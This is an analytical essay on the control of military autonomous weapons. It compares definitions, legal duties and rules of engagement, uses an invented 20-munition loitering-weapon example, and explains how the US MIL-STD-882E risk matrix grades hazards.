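# Managing the Risks of Military AI: How Autonomous Weapons Differ from Existing Weapons and How Their Behaviour Is Limited

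## Autonomous weapons and the rules that already govern force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying the particular object, person or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. A radar reveals its position by transmitting, so the Harpy's task was fairly narrow. Newer weapons use cameras and trained software, and can in principle find targets that emit no signal. In February 2025, Russia deployed one such weapon, the V2U, which reportedly uses AI to select and strike targets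 without radio contact with an operator.

Armed forces already control their weapons through safety engineering, trials, legal review, standing orders and command approval. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran two of the Pentagon's AI organisations, argues in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that AI is not exempt from these controls, and that the scrutiny would surprise most people outside the military. But he also accepts that AI brings risks that the older controls did not have to address.

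### Who picks the target

The definition above comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and the American wording is under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The American categories depend on what the operator does and very little on how sophisticated the machine is.

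A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to the target after a person has chosen it and fired. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as a person decides which ones to attack.

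An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system chooses its own targets, but an operator can watch it and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. It counts as autonomous because it needs no one's consent to fire. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as this kind of weapon, with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator still makes the final call. If that is right, crews are using it as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the same aircraft would change category if its owners changed the procedure. This makes it hard for outsiders to check which category a weapon belongs to. After a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked there autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes.

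A decision support system is software that proposes targets, plans or priorities to people but does not itself apply force. A well-known example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Shanahan set up to bring AI into intelligence collection and analysis. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues, however, that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever carries the warhead. The argument seems strongest where a person approves the software's proposals too fast to examine them, because the software has then effectively selected the targets.

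Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class such as a particular model of tank. A weapon told to attack any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, because its operator has not selected a target in the required sense. Just Security describes a less clear hypothetical case, in which a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous.

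### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a commander has 20 single-use loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that carry warheads, fly over an area until they find a target, and then dive onto it. Each flies at 30 metres a second for 40 minutes. They search a 6 km by 6 km area for mobile air-defence launchers, which are vehicles that carry anti-aircraft missiles. Each munition recognises launchers with an image classifier, software that has learned from labelled pictures to sort camera images into categories. The munitions are connected to an operator by a radio link that may fail.

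Each munition can cross the box in 200 seconds, and in forty minutes it could fly 72 km, twelve times the box's width. A munition that drifted over the edge early in its flight could end up tens of kilometres away with its warhead intact, so limited fuel alone cannot keep it in the box.

These are autonomous weapons under the American definition, because people have chosen only a class of target, "mobile air-defence launchers", and not a particular launcher. If the operator can call off an attack over the radio, the weapons are also operator-supervised. That label describes their design, so it would still apply if the radio link failed, even though the operator could no longer supervise them.

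### Risk to the mission, the force and civilians

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A munition's motor cutting out over an empty field is fairly likely but does little harm, whereas a munition misidentifying a school bus as a launcher should be very unlikely but would be catastrophic. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues add a third consideration, the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. An error rate from trials in open desert is weaker evidence of how a weapon will perform over a wooded valley than over similar desert.

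According to Shanahan, commanders deciding whether to deploy a weapon consider two kinds of risk. Risk to mission concerns how much the weapon would help the mission succeed, and how much going without it would hurt, given what it would take in people, equipment and money. Risk to force concerns whether using the weapon, or not using it, makes harm to the commander's own and allied personnel more likely. For example, one of the 20 munitions may dive on a friendly vehicle of roughly the right shape, but the launchers may shoot down a friendly aircraft the next morning if the munitions stay on the ground.

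Neither question covers civilians, who can bear most of the harm when a weapon errs and who have no say in the decision. Shanahan does list fewer civilian casualties among the aims of weapon development, and the U.S. Department of Defense requires senior reviewers to check that an autonomous weapon's design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets". Risk to civilians is best treated as a third question, because a commander who counts it as part of risk to mission can end up accepting more harm to civilians for the sake of military success without noticing.

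Civilian methods for grading the risks of AI include the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal. Shanahan calls this a useful starting point, but the Act does not cover military AI, and its levels cannot simply be applied to weapons. A civilian product that kills someone has failed, whereas a munition that destroys a launcher, and perhaps the soldiers in it, has done what it was built to do. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that combatants and non-combatants face different thresholds of risk in war, while a civilian scheme would normally protect everyone its product might injure. An enemy will also try to make the weapon fail by jamming the radio, putting out decoys and hiding launchers among ordinary trucks. Refusing to act, which is a safe default for a medical device, for example, is rarely safe in war. In its definition of failure,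 the U.S. Department of Defense states that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and does not mean never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Deciding what level is acceptable is difficult, and a definition cannot settle it.

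### Three duties in attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, puts three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In the invented case, a missile launcher is a lawful target, but a crane lorry with a similar outline is not.

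Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. This does not require zero civilian deaths. Lawfulness depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so an attack that hurt no one may still have been unlawful. A launcher alone on a hillside and the same launcher beside a full block of flats require separate judgements, but a classifier trained only to recognise launchers cannot distinguish the two situations.

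Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the duty of precaution, which is to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined the treaty, though it accepts all three duties as part of the law of war. The duty to cancel is the difficult one to meet with the 20 munitions. If a column of refugees enters the box ten minutes after launch and the radio link is down, the commander may know that the attack should stop but be unable to stop it.

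All three duties apply to people, not munitions, and Shanahan holds that humans remain accountable for unlawful outcomes whatever means they use. Whoever orders the launch must therefore be satisfied in advance about everything the munitions might plausibly do over 40 minutes in an area of 36 square kilometres.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. The law of war binds every party to a conflict and changes slowly, whereas rules of engagement apply to one force or coalition for one operation, and its commanders can rewrite them overnight. They cannot permit anything the law forbids, but they are very often stricter than the law, for diplomatic, political or purely tactical reasons. For example, the law might allow a strike on a launcher 2 km from a neutral country's border, but the rules of engagement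 might prohibit all strikes within 5 km of that border because a stray munition could bring the neutral country into the war.

A lawful strike can therefore still breach orders, and following orders does not make a strike lawful. The U.S. Department of Defense accordingly lists rules of engagement separately from the law of war and treaties when it sets out what commanders and operators must obey. It also lists separate weapon system safety rules, which deal with accidents such as a warhead going off in storage. Staff must turn some of these orders into settings before launching an autonomous weapon, because people may be unable to apply them afterwards.

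### From design to withdrawal

Different people can block a weapon at different points. The American arrangements are the easiest to follow because, as Shanahan wrote in 2024, no other military had published a document like the Pentagon's directive. The outline below is for an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, such as one that searches for enemy launchers.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
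|---|---|---|
| Design | A military service sets out what the weapon is for and where it should work; lawyers make a preliminary review | The service proposes; three senior Pentagon officials must approve before formal development |
| Development and testing | Engineers build the system; testers try it in simulation and in the field | The service's programme and test officials, with central Pentagon test offices setting standards and judging results |
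| Fielding | The weapon becomes available for real operations, even if it is only a prototype | Senior officials again, after a full legal review |
| Use | Commanders plan missions; trained operators activate the weapon | The operational commander, within the law, the rules of engagement and the terms of approval |
| Change in service | Software, targets, surroundings or enemy countermeasures change | The service and test officials decide on new tests; a substantial change goes back to the senior officials |
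| Withdrawal | The service takes the weapon out of its stocks | Ordinarily the service that owns it; the directive sets out no procedure |

Risk assessment runs alongside all of this. Shanahan describes it as starting in the design phase and growing more specific with each simulation, trial and exercise, until testers can define the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the conditions of place, time, weather, target type and enemy countermeasures for which it was designed and tested. Some risk always remains, and a named official must formally decide to proceed despite it, both at fielding and again before use. This decision is called risk acceptance. The officials who approve fielding have the test reports but do not know exactly where the weapon will be used, perhaps years later, while the commander who uses it knows the location but may never have read the reports. The division of labour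 in the table therefore works only if the commander receives the operating envelope in a form that a busy staff can use.

### Three kinds of limit

Shanahan describes a mix of technical, policy and procedural controls that together reduce the worst outcomes while still letting the weapon do its job. A limit, in this sense, is anything that restricts what a weapon may do.

Technical limits are built into the weapon. For the 20 munitions, the obvious one is a geofence, software that compares each munition's position with the edges of the box and turns it back before it crosses them. Blanchard and colleagues list geofencing among the available safeguards, along with remote deactivation and caps on how long a weapon may operate. An onboard geofence can keep working when the radio link fails, but it depends on the munition's ability to determine its position, which an enemy may also interfere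 with.

People carry out procedural limits. The launch crew might have to check the latest surveillance pictures for civilian traffic in the target area, and hold the launch if the pictures are more than 15 minutes old. The crew can notice things that no classifier has been trained to recognise, such as a funeral procession or a queue for water. But tired crews skip steps, and the check covers only the moment when someone looks.

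Policy limits come from higher authority. A headquarters might allow the munitions to attack only air-defence equipment, or forbid their use near towns. Such an order can keep the weapon away from places where its other safeguards would be less reliable. But it affects a munition in flight only if someone has already written it into the software or the crew's launch drill.

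## Finding where an autonomous system differs from existing weapons

Before choosing limits for a new weapon, reviewers need to know which parts of it existing controls already cover. The airframe, motor, fuse and warhead of a loitering munition, for example, all have predecessors, and armed forces know how to test them. Reviewers can compare the new weapon with the closest existing one by asking the same questions about both. Existing controls will probably still work where the answers match, but a difference may mean that one of them no longer does.

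The existing weapon most similar to the 20 munitions is the Harpy. It also hunts for air-defence equipment that nobody selected individually, but finds it by its radar transmissions instead of by camera. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes older weapons of the Harpy's kind as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. On this comparison, the munitions are new mostly in how they recognise a launcher, not in their long unsupervised flight.

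With only one comparison, though, a manufacturer seeking approval can pick whichever existing weapon makes its product look ordinary. The table therefore compares the munitions with four other systems. A naval mine explodes when a ship touches it or comes near enough to trip its sensors. A radar-homing missile flies towards an enemy radar's transmissions. An automatic ship-defence gun, such as the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit the ship. The last column covers software that assigns targets to many drones. The answers describe typical versions, and particular models will differ.

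| Question | Naval mine | Radar-homing missile | Ship-defence gun on automatic | The 20 munitions | Target-assigning software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the individual target? | Nobody; any ship that trips the trigger | Usually the crew, who choose a radar or a type of radar | The gun's computer, among objects flying at the ship | The munition, within a class that people chose | The software, with or without a person's approval |
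| How much time and ground lie between the last human decision and impact? | Months or years, but no ground if the mine is moored | Minutes; tens of kilometres | Minutes or hours after the crew switch it on; a few kilometres | Up to 40 minutes; 36 square kilometres | Seconds to hours; anywhere the drones can reach |
| Did people write the recognition rules, or did software learn them from data? | People wrote them | People wrote them, as a library of radar signals | People wrote them, as limits on speed, course and distance | Software learned them | Usually a mixture |
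| Does the software change after approval? | Rarely | Yes, when the library grows | Occasionally | Probably often, as launchers change appearance | Often |
| Does it learn in use? | No | No | No | No; the classifier is fixed before launch | Possibly |
| Does every copy share the same flaw? | Yes, but each mine threatens only passing ships | Yes, if the library is wrong | Yes, but each gun protects one ship | Yes, and all 20 search the same box | One copy may direct the whole force |
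| Can anyone explain an error? | Usually, from the trigger settings | Usually, from the signal and the library | Usually, from the recorded track | Only in part | With difficulty, across several sensors, programs and people |

### The safeguard that each difference weakens

When people select only a class of target, such as launchers, they approve a description rather than a particular launcher that someone has looked at. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes autonomous weapons as carrying out general decisions that people made in advance, with the weapon filling in the particulars. Approving targets this way weakens command approval and the duty to verify the target, because nobody can verify an object that the weapon has not yet found.

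Time and distance weaken the legal judgement that the commander makes before launch. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a long attack, or a fast-changing setting, could make that judgement obsolete. In 40 minutes, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second travels 24 km, four times the width of the munitions' box. By the end of the flight, the traffic in the box may be entirely different from what the launch crew checked. The ship-defence gun leaves people even less time to react, since a missile moving at 300 metres a second travels the last 2 km in under seven seconds. But the gun covers a small area around its own crew, who have a fair idea of what is in that area.

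Testing and design inspection reveal less about a weapon that has learned to recognise its targets. If a gun's rule is to fire only at objects closing faster than 200 metres a second, an engineer can read the rule and test the gun at 199 and 201. A classifier has no such rule to read. It might have learned to recognise a launcher by its missile tubes, or by the kind of track launchers happened to stand on in the training pictures, and an inspector can't simply look up which. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the resulting weakness "brittleness", a steep fall in performance outside the training data, sometimes after changes a person would think irrelevant.

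Software updates undermine the test reports and the legal review because both describe a particular version. Adding a new radar to a missile's signal library usually leaves the other entries unchanged, but retraining an image classifier to recognise a newly camouflaged launcher can unintentionally change its response to every other vehicle, including crane lorries.

A weapon that learns in use would pose a more serious problem, because nobody would have tested the version that strikes the target. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) think that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the necessary trials. They also think it is unlawful to field a weapon that can rewrite its own programming, partly because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Shanahan suggests that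 most states might rule out autonomous weapons that both learn in use and allow no human intervention, and in 2024 he knew of none in service or development. The 20 munitions do not learn in use, since their classifier stays the same from launch to impact.

Shared flaws undermine the common safety engineering practice of relying on separate items to fail independently. Suppose each of the 20 munitions has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more will err is less than 1 in 700,000. If they all share a flaw and meet similar crane lorries, the chance that all 20 err together could approach 1 in 100. The expected number of errors is 0.2 in both cases, so a trial that measured only the average error rate would not reveal the difference.

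Errors that nobody can explain make accidents harder to investigate, which in turn makes it harder to fix the weapon and hold people accountable. Blanchard and Bruun identify two obstacles. Complex software is opaque, and a weapon's behaviour reflects choices by designers, data suppliers, testers and commanders, perhaps years apart (the "many hands problem"). Investigators might establish that a munition hit a crane lorry because its classifier gave the lorry a high score for being a launcher, but still not know why the score was high or whether a retrained version would repeat the mistake.

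### The dispute over novelty

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon. Governments usually classify weapons by their munition (chemical or nuclear, say), by how the munition reaches its target, or by purpose, such as shooting down aircraft. Autonomy does not fit this scheme because engineers can add it to almost any weapon. It is also a poor guide to danger. Few people worry about a robot that plans its own path, but many worry about facial recognition that picks out human targets, and anti-personnel mines are objectionable even without AI.

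Conn and colleagues propose that reviewers look at capabilities instead. A public database would record what each capability does, how engineers programmed it and its known risks. Each weapon would also have a longer, probably secret file covering its dependence on outside networks, the people responsible at each stage and the ways its capabilities might interact. Recording these interactions seems especially useful. In the invented case, a navigation error could carry a munition over a nearby town, where a classifier that worked well among hillside tracks would encounter buses and cranes. Testing each component separately might reveal nothing wrong with the classifier.

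Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on Pentagon policy, take a similar view in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is, and they cite precedents going back to a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor hoped to guide boats and torpedoes the same way.

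Shanahan is confident in the existing rules, but he lists four risks that developers of traditional weapons did not typically face. Roughly, the "control problem" is whether people can keep a system within bounds, the "black box problem" is whether they can see why it did something, and the "accountability problem" is who answers for the result. The fourth risk is online learning, in which a system learns while in use.

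The naval mine is a counterexample to part of this list. Its owners generally cannot call it back, and if it sinks a fishing boat three years later, finding the person responsible may be very hard. Problems of control and accountability therefore existed long before AI. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 addressed the control problem by banning anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings. That rule fits the approach of Conn and colleagues fairly well, since it left mines legal and banned one behaviour. It would also be a sensible model for a rule on munitions that leave their assigned area.

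The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines the weapon partly by what sets it off, which is the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Governments have therefore already based a legal category on the absence of a human decision about the individual target. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, although mines are a much narrower category than weapons with some autonomy.

Navies have let the ship-defence gun select targets since the 1980s, so target selection by machine is not new. The gun follows simple rules and covers a small area, and its crew are aboard the ship and can switch it off. If engineers replaced its limits on speed and course with a classifier trained to tell attack drones from birds and light aircraft, it would still be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but four answers in the table would change. Its recognition would be learned, it would probably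 be updated more often, every ship in the fleet could share a blind spot that no engineer had written, and its errors would be harder to explain.

This suggests that Conn and colleagues are right about autonomy and that Shanahan is right about half of the risks he lists as novel. Opacity and online learning are new, at least on this scale, while control and accountability are old problems that opacity makes worse. Shanahan concludes that he sees no substantive difference between assessing accountability with AI and without it, which seems inconsistent with calling it a novel risk. Most likely, both claims hold in part because the same people remain answerable, but the evidence needed to hold them to account is harder to get.

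Simmons-Edler and colleagues make much the same distinction, using a two-part test for whether a military system needs extra oversight. First, machine learning must be necessary to the system's function and create risks specific to AI. Second, a capability that depends on machine learning must help to decide, or advise on, the use of lethal force. Ordinary mines, heat-seeking missiles and the Harpy fail the first part. The 20 munitions meet both. The researchers support the test mainly with the known behaviour of machine learning and example scenarios, such as a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is good evidence that such errors can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in combat.

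### Software that proposes or assigns targets

The last column of the table is the hardest to classify. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, whereas decision support systems can contribute to all four. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, but if a decision support system makes the same mistake, somebody still has to believe it and act on it before it causes harm.

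That person protects civilians only if given the time and the means to disagree. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and excessive trust in machines can turn decision support into a "de facto" autonomous weapon, whose operator passively approves what the software recommends. They cite Habsora, an Israeli system reportedly used in Gaza, where people formally authorise each strike but the arrangement reportedly favours rapid recommendations with few obstacles before an attack. The American Patriot air-defence missile, like the Altius, can change category without a change of design. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage the target, and in "auto-fire" mode the system decides.

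CSIS wants targeting software to count as a weapon. It would extend the American definition to any "agent" that meets it, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software commanding one. Its main example is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Delta now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports from civilians. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that the software coordinating them has become the real fighting system. But CSIS also reports that a typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Delta is therefore better evidence that targeting software may come to select and engage targets by itself than that it already does.

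Horowitz and Kahn disagree, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations article that decision support systems "are not weapon systems", because people decide whether to accept a recommendation and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. This argument is persuasive only where people make a real decision about the recommendation.

The CSIS proposal is inconsistent about which software it covers. Its definition requires that the software can act without further intervention by an operator, but CSIS also writes that the policy would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. The second description is far broader and could include software that only ranks intelligence reports for an analyst. The narrower definition seems more workable. It would cover a program that assigned the 20 munitions to launchers by itself, and a reviewer who examined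 only the munitions would miss any error in that program. The definition would not cover software whose human approver never refuses, so that software needs a check on how the approver actually works.

The law is also unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun consider it clear that autonomous weapons need a review under Article 36, but much less clear that decision-support systems do, especially components such as critical software. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that software built into a weapon platform needs review because it is a "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use weapons needs review because it can be a "method".

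### What a definition lets in or leaves out

On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts agreed by consensus on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, but not yet on a binding definition. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can, without intervention by a human operator, identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

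The change in wording may be larger than it looks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the two were not "functionally integrated" under the old wording. The new wording, "operate together", could cover a looser network in which different sensors find the target on different days, and nobody could say in advance which parts made up the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new wording has the same meaning as the old. Sari doubts this, and adds that the word "capable" might cover sensors and software simply because they could contribute to an autonomous attack, perhaps making them subject to Article 36 review.

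Governments have also argued over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers the UN talks, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many other countries thought the word unnecessary, because the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality and autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy property. Lundgren and Wood object that the agreed wording is too broad even though it refers to loss of life, because it could cover a system that shoots only at objects but can kill people with falling debris.

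Lundgren and Wood think the usual definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, is also too broad. It covers radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, and arguably even a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and "engages" them with propaganda. Stricter definitions are too narrow. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood would keep a short basic definition and add terms for particular purposes, such as specifying whether the targets are people.

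The next table applies five definitions to four cases. Some entries are arguable because the drafters did not have these cases in mind.

| Definition | Naval mine | Ship-defence gun on automatic | The 20 munitions | Software whose proposals a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American directive (2023) | Out; the directive excludes mines by name | In | In | Out |
| UN characterisation (2026) | Unclear; a mine may not "identify" anything | Unclear; it fires at missiles, but debris can kill | In | Possibly in, if it operates together with a weapon |
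| Former British definition | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Test by Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Out | Out, if people wrote its rules | In | In, if it depends on machine learning |
| CSIS proposal (2026) | Unclear; a mine is hardly an "agent" | In | In | Out under the definition, in under the wider description |

The American and British entries for the munitions show how much a definition can matter. The same 20 aircraft would need senior review in the United States, but under the old British definition a minister could have truthfully said they were not autonomous.

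Definitions also explain part of the disagreement over Russia's V2U drone. Just Security notes that the description of the V2U as an autonomous loitering munition comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

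CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that the weapon select and engage the target by itself. A V2U that followed a programmed route to a supply road and then picked a lorry by itself would meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's. This difference explains part of the contradiction, but not the later statement about "fully autonomous" systems.

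Investigators could examine a captured V2U drone to identify its camera, its processor and perhaps its recognition software. They would find it much harder to learn from the wreckage whether the crew had chosen a particular vehicle before launch, or how often drones of the same type had struck the wrong vehicle.

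## Grading the risk

Someone has to judge how dangerous a weapon is before troops use it, whichever definition it falls under. In the American system, engineers give each hazard a grade. The grade determines how senior the official who signs for the remaining risk must be, and a related score determines how closely engineers must examine the software.

Both come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which applies to lorry brakes as well as missile guidance. A Pentagon working group has been reviewing the standard since 2021, but it has no successor yet. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) reports that the group listed 31 civilian standards that might replace it, found one worth evaluating, and rejected that one partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. Change 1, an amendment of September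 2023, added civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition still had to be recommended and approved. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP* (May 2026), which sets out a test centre's safety rules, still relies on 882E with Change 1.

### The American risk matrix

Engineers first list hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unplanned death, injury or damage. They then give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss at least a day's work, and Negligible covers anything less. The standard describes the probability levels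 in words, and an optional appendix adds the numbers below.

| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable: 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional: 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote: 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
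| E, Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A Catastrophic hazard is never graded Low, however small its probability. A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur, and no amount of training, doctrine or warning can move a hazard to that level.

The number bands are less scientific than they look. According to a briefing for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose them and jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels to divide by ten each time. A weapon that errs once in 2,000 uses therefore gets the same level as one that errs once in 900,000.

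The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who may accept each grade of risk. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept Serious risks, and the acquisition executive of the whole service can accept High risks. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the weapon's users, equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, must also agree. Titles are changing, and under the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), Air Force programme executive officers became portfolio acquisition executives in July. These approvals are separate from the senior review that some autonomous weapons also need.

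A service can field a weapon with a High risk if its acquisition executive signs off on it, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures. The standard also ranks the measures that might lower the grade. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by changes that make it less likely or less severe, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. For example, they should avoid relying only on a launch crew's check of surveillance pictures to prevent an attack on a school bus.

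### One sortie or a thousand

Suppose that one in 500 sorties, each a single flight by one munition, ends in an attack on something that is not a target. That is a fifth of the 1 in 100 rate used earlier to illustrate shared flaws. The warhead could kill whoever is in the vehicle, so the severity is Catastrophic. A probability of 0.2% is Occasional. Together, these ratings put the hazard in cell 1C, which is High risk.

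If the force flies 1,000 sorties and the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong attack is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 86%, which is graded Frequent. The cell changes from 1C to 1A, but both are High and need the same signature. For a munition ten times more reliable, the choice of unit also changes the required signature.

| What the assessor counts | Chance if 1 sortie in 500 goes wrong | Grade | Chance if 1 in 5,000 goes wrong | Grade |
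|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sortie | 0.2% | 1C, High | 0.02% | 1D, Serious |
| One launch of all 20 munitions | 3.9% | 1B, High | 0.4% | 1C, High |
| 1,000 sorties | 86% | 1A, High | 18% | 1A, High |

The standard lets a programme measure risk per missile firing, flight hour, year of service or lifetime of one item, provided that it records its choice. Measuring risk over the lifetime of one item makes single-use weapons look safer than they are. A loitering munition flies only one sortie, whereas a reusable drone with identical software might fly 1,000 and so be graded 1A.

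A defender of the standard could object to calling the 1,000-sortie risk Frequent. For whole fleets, the standard defines a Frequent accident as one "continuously experienced", which hardly describes two wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties. The fleet wording for Occasional, "will occur several times", is closer. The words and the numbers can thus give different levels for the same weapon, and an assessor under pressure may be tempted to use whichever gives the lower level.

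Shared flaws can also make the matrix understate the risk. A thousand sorties amount to 50 launches of 20 munitions. Suppose errors always occur together, so that each launch has a 1 in 500 chance of all 20 munitions attacking the wrong things. The chance of at least one bad launch in 50 is then only 9.5%, and the level improves from Frequent to Probable. But the expected number of wrong attacks is still two, and a single bad launch could now destroy 20 civilian vehicles. The matrix does not show this because Catastrophic begins at one death and has no upper limit.

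The best unit probably depends on the decision. Engineers comparing two classifiers need the error rate per sortie, and a commander needs the chance of an error on the launch being planned. A government deciding whether to buy the weapon should look at the whole campaign, because the people living under the flight paths will be exposed to all of it. To bring the risk over 1,000 sorties down to Serious, the munitions would have to err less often than about once in a million sorties.

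### How much control the software has

The standard states that estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and that the estimate cannot be based on historical data. It therefore adds a second scale, which measures how much control the software has over hardware that could hurt someone.

The scale has five categories. In category 1, the software acts and nobody can reliably step in to prevent an accident. In category 2, a person or an independent mechanism has time to intervene. In category 3, the software issues commands that someone else must complete, and there are several independent safeguards. Software in category 4 only informs decisions, and software in category 5 does not affect safety. The standard labels the first two categories "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but it applies these labels to software functions, and they do not match the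 Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Engineers combine the category with the severity to get a software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding score. The munitions' attack software is in category 1 when the radio link is down, and arguably in category 2 when the link works and the operator has time to call off a dive. The index is 1 in both cases because the possible harm is Catastrophic. Engineers must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they leave any of this undone, the programme manager must pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

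This sensibly avoids inventing probabilities, but it suits conventional software better than a classifier, because engineers cannot read a classifier's learned rules in its code. Green pointed out in a 2023 briefing that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

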